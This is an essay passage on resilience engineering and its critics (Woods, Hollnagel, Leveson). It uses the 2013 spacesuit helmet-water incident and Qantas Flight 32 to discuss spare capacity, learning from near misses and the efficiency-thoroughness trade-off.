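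If a neighbouring unit sends half its people to help another, it can handle only half as many jobs of its own. Woods therefore thinks lending depends on trust that the other unit will help in return, and expects less lending where managers judge each unit only by its own results.

Woods describes three ways this can break down. A unit may respond too slowly to keep up as problems multiply, like the crew that calls at minute 50. Several units may pursue sensible local goals that interfere with one another. Or people may keep using an approach that no longer fits and explain away the evidence against it. Woods's example of the last is the *Columbia* accident, where NASA discounted signs of danger under pressure to keep to its plans.

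### Four abilities and a trade-off

According to Hollnagel, a resilient organisation can anticipate what might happen, monitor what is happening, respond to it and learn from what has happened. Woods replaces "monitor" with "synchronize" because he is more concerned with how different groups coordinate.

Hollnagel also describes a trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness. People at work rarely have time to check everything, so they take shortcuts, such as accepting the most likely explanation for a fault. Most shortcuts work, and few organisations could operate for a day without them. An investigator who finds that a shortcut contributed to an accident may therefore find that people took the same shortcut on hundreds of days when nothing went wrong.

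This makes it hard to learn from experience which shortcuts are dangerous. Suppose one leak in 200 comes from a life-threatening fault (again, an invented figure), and a team assumes that every leak is harmless. The chance that its first 100 leaks are all harmless is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. In that case, the team will have saved itself 100 investigations and seen no sign that the shortcut is dangerous.

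### Water in a helmet

On 9 July 2013 the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano returned from a spacewalk outside the International Space Station with between half a litre and a litre of water in his helmet. According to NASA's *International Space Station (ISS) EVA Suit Water Intrusion* (2013), the crew thought the water might have come from his drink bag. Parmitano's partner had seen no water just before they entered the airlock, so it seemed to have appeared while the airlock was filling with air. Parmitano had been leaning forward at the time, and could have squeezed the bag with his chest and opened its valve with his chin.

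Controllers on the ground accepted this and told him to use a new bag. Nobody mentioned the water at either briefing before the next spacewalk, a week later. In fact, debris had blocked small holes in the device that separates water from the suit's air, and water was spilling into the ventilation system.

| Time on 16 July (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:41 | Parmitano reports water on the back of his head and doubts that it came from the bag |
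| 12:46 | He now guesses that it did come from the bag |
| 12:51 | He reports that the water is increasing and isn't from the bag |
| 12:53 | His partner estimates that there is half a litre behind his head |
| 12:54 | Controllers discuss the empty drink bag as the likely source |
| 12:57 to 13:00 | Crew and controllers consider sweat, urine, the water tanks and the cooling garment |
| 13:05 | Mission control ends the spacewalk |
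| 13:38 | The crew remove his helmet |

On the way back, the water spread over Parmitano's eyes, nose and ears. He could see so little that he felt his way along his safety cable. Between 1 and 1.5 litres collected in the helmet, and he could have drowned. According to NASA, the decision to end the spacewalk took about 23 minutes. His helmet came off 57 minutes after he first reported the water.

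The investigators didn't use Hollnagel's list, but they found weaknesses in all four abilities on it. The engineers had not anticipated the danger, because they expected water from the ventilation system to cling to the helmet instead of the astronaut's head. They also expected a large leak to stall the suit's fan, as it had on Earth. Monitoring was poor because small amounts of water had come to seem normal, and the suit sent its readings to the ground only once every two minutes. NASA had to recommend writing rules for responding to water in a helmet.

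The most important failure was not learning from the first leak, since a proper investigation would probably have found the fault and led managers to postpone the second spacewalk. Several controllers thought a formal report would start a long process, disrupt their preparations and find nothing important. Staff also tended not to request astronauts' time for anything except science, because they expected managers to refuse. In effect, junior staff were making decisions about risk for the whole programme.

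The same pressure caused another dangerous shortcut within days. The crew dried the suit with a vacuum cleaner, following a procedure that ground staff had tried only on a suit that didn't work, to see whether the parts fitted. The suction opened a valve on the suit's emergency oxygen tank and drew pure oxygen towards the electrical appliance, but nothing caught fire. Some interviewees said they had felt pressure to dry the suit at the next opportunity instead of testing the procedure properly.

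NASA seems to have learned to take water in a helmet seriously. In March 2022 a crew found a thin film of water, 8 to 10 inches across, inside a helmet after a spacewalk. According to *ISS EVA80 EMU Water in the Helmet Failure and Associated Analytical Response*, this was enough to start an investigation, whereas in 2013 NASA had only replaced the drink bag after finding half a litre. But by 2022 NASA already knew that water in a helmet could kill, so this is weak evidence that it would respond well to an unfamiliar warning.

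### Qantas Flight 32

On 4 November 2010 a Qantas Airbus A380 was climbing out of Singapore with 469 people on board when a turbine disc in one of its engines burst. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) reports that debris damaged about 650 wires. One fragment cut a bundle in the left wing, and another cut a bundle in the belly that contained backups for some of the same systems. The damage exceeded the predictions in aircraft certification guidance for such a failure.

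The A380 has a monitoring system that ranks faults by importance and displays a procedure for each. The pilots are supposed to finish one procedure before starting the next. This works well for a few faults, but the engine failure affected the hydraulics, electrics, brakes, fuel system and flight controls at once. The crew told air traffic control that they would need about 30 minutes to work through the messages, but it took them about 50.

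They had that time because the aircraft remained controllable and had plenty of fuel, whereas the crew of Flight 1549 had only three and a half minutes. The Qantas captain circled near the airport and reviewed the decision often. The cockpit also had five pilots instead of the usual three, because one captain was training to assess other pilots and another was supervising him. While the captain flew and the first officer worked through the procedures, the second officer went into the cabin to look at the damage. A Qantas pilot travelling as a passenger pointed out a fuel leak, which a camera on the tail showed on the entertainment screens.

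The crew questioned what the screen showed. When it displayed a fault in a hydraulic system powered by two engines that were still running, they wondered whether the monitoring system had failed. They checked other displays, decided it was probably working and carried on. Some later messages contained instructions to transfer fuel between tanks, but the crew refused because they didn't trust the damaged fuel system.

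The extra pilots entered the aircraft's maximum landing weight and nine broken systems into the landing software, which could not find a safe landing distance. Up to that weight, the software applied a safety allowance for each broken system, and the allowances compounded. If each were 10 per cent (an invented figure), nine would multiply the distance by about 2.4. The pilots then entered the actual weight, about 41 tonnes above the maximum. At that weight the software applied the allowance only once, and it calculated that the aircraft could stop with 100 metres to spare.

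The aircraft landed almost an hour and three quarters after the engine failed, and it stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway. Airbus later calculated that with maximum braking it would have needed only 2,300 of the runway's 4,000 metres. The software's stacked allowances, which resemble the box in robust optimisation, nearly ruled out the best available runway.

On the ground, fuel was leaking near very hot brakes, and one engine ran for another three hours because nobody could shut it down. Firefighters covered the fuel with foam, and the captain had the passengers leave by stairs from a single door on the other side of the aircraft. Cabin crew stood ready at the other doors in case they needed the escape slides. Nobody on board was hurt.

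Flight 32 is a good example of people handling a combination of faults that no single procedure covered. It is weaker evidence that they succeeded by departing from the plan, since the ATSB concluded that they managed the event "in accordance with standard operating procedures and practices". The ATSB also thought that the usual crew would probably have coped without the two extra captains, though perhaps more slowly. Simulator tests showed that the damaged aircraft still had enough redundancy to fly safely. The designers' margins gave the crew time to respond well.

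### What spare capacity costs

Three of the things that helped on Flight 32 (time, extra people and training) look wasteful on a normal day. Queueing theory shows why cutting them is tempting and what it does. In the simplest model, jobs arrive at random at a single crew and vary randomly in length. If the crew is busy a share ρ of the time, the average wait before it starts a job is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × the average length of a job.

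When a crew is busy 80 per cent of the time, people wait on average four times as long as a typical job takes. At 90 per cent the crew does an eighth more work, but the wait rises to nine times the length of a job, and at 95 per cent to 19 times. The extra work appears in every month's figures, but the longer wait may not matter until there is an emergency.

NASA's investigators recommended several kinds of spare capacity. They wanted more staff to clear a backlog and support more frequent repairs. They wanted a backup way to do critical work outside the station, such as robots or Russian spacewalks. They also wanted controllers to practise emergencies from start to finish, in simulations that could end early if the controllers called off the spacewalk. The investigators acknowledged that all of this competes with the science the station exists to do.

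Authority to stop work also has a drawback, because most alarms are false. A controller who ends a spacewalk over a leaking drink bag wastes hours of preparation, but will hesitate next time if managers criticise the decision. Woods wants organisations to give more initiative to the people closest to the work, and warns that the threat of punishment for decisions that look wrong in hindsight discourages it. He accepts that too much undirected initiative leaves groups working against one another, but doesn't say how much is right.

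### Cases chosen after the event

Woods says the key evidence comes from case studies in which people either adapted successfully or ran out of capacity to adapt. Researchers have collected these from emergency departments, armies, space mission control and companies that run large websites. The studies are good at showing how people cope, but they can't show how much a given amount of spare capacity improves the odds of success, because the researchers chose the cases knowing how they ended.

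The theory can also fit almost any outcome, because a system that collapses can be said to have lacked graceful extensibility and one that survives to have had enough. Woods tries to avoid this circularity by proposing that organisations measure how much of their capacity is already in use. This is practical for hospital beds or repair crews, but much harder for mission control in July 2013, which had enough people but didn't sufficiently question whether a drink bag had leaked.

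A convincing test would measure spare capacity in many similar organisations before anything went wrong, then compare how they handled surprises. A better test would randomly assign some of them extra staff or training. Without such results, a manager can't weigh the cost of a reserve crew against its benefit in the way that Forghani and colleagues could for hydrogen storage.

Woods also claims that as systems grow larger and more tightly connected, their average performance improves but a greater share of their failures are large. He cites Carlson and Doyle's work on highly optimised tolerance, but that work doesn't show that failures have grown larger in any particular industry. Leveson points to aviation, which has become far more complex while its accident rate has fallen sharply.

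### Leveson's objections

Hollnagel later developed his ideas under the name Safety-II, which aims to make as many things as possible go right. He contrasted it with "Safety-I", which he described as the usual approach of mostly reacting to things that go wrong. *The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020) groups Safety-II with resilience engineering and two other movements, "Safety Differently" and "Human and Organizational Performance". The number of labels makes it harder to say exactly what any study has tested.

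Leveson (2020) complains in *Safety III* that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years, and *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) develops the argument. Hospitals sterilise their instruments without waiting for an outbreak, and engineers have long searched for hazards before building anything. Hollnagel presents anticipation as a feature of Safety-II, but Leveson finds no method for it in the Safety-II literature, while ordinary safety engineering has many.

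Leveson also thinks "going right" is too vague to be useful. A chemical plant can meet its production quota every day while poisoning the land around it, so more things going right needn't mean fewer going wrong.

The most serious objection is that success is a poor guide to risk. When nothing goes wrong, people conclude that the risk has fallen, although it may be unchanged. Leveson believes that most major accidents follow from this kind of overconfidence. The years in which small amounts of water in helmets did no harm fit this pattern well.

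Woods has a partial answer. He wants organisations to study surprises that people caught in time, before one causes an accident, rather than simply repeat what worked. The spacewalk of 9 July was a success by most measures, since the astronauts did their work and came home unhurt, but a team in the habit of studying surprises would have asked where half a litre of water had come from. On this view, organisations can learn from success, but only by looking for signs of failure in it, which Leveson also recommends.

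A deeper disagreement is about how far safety should depend on people adapting. As the blog post *safe by design* (2020) describes it, Leveson considers such dependence dangerous and a sign that the designers haven't controlled the hazards. Resilience engineers reply that it is inevitable, because every design is incomplete. They add that adaptation usually helps, but investigators notice it mainly when it contributes to an accident. The post sees merit in both views.

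Wildavsky's case for anticipation supports Leveson when engineers can identify the hazard. Leveson gives the example of hospital tubing with connectors that won't fit the wrong tube. These cost more than universal connectors but protect patients better than a rule telling tired nurses to check. For hazards that nobody has identified, Leveson, too, wants systems that leave people free to handle unexpected events.

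NASA's investigators recommended both approaches. They asked for a study of options, including a redesign to separate the suit's water and air systems, which would prevent this kind of leak whoever was on duty. They also told staff to ask senior managers for astronauts' time instead of assuming the answer would be no. A redesign would take years, and the station might need an emergency spacewalk at any time.
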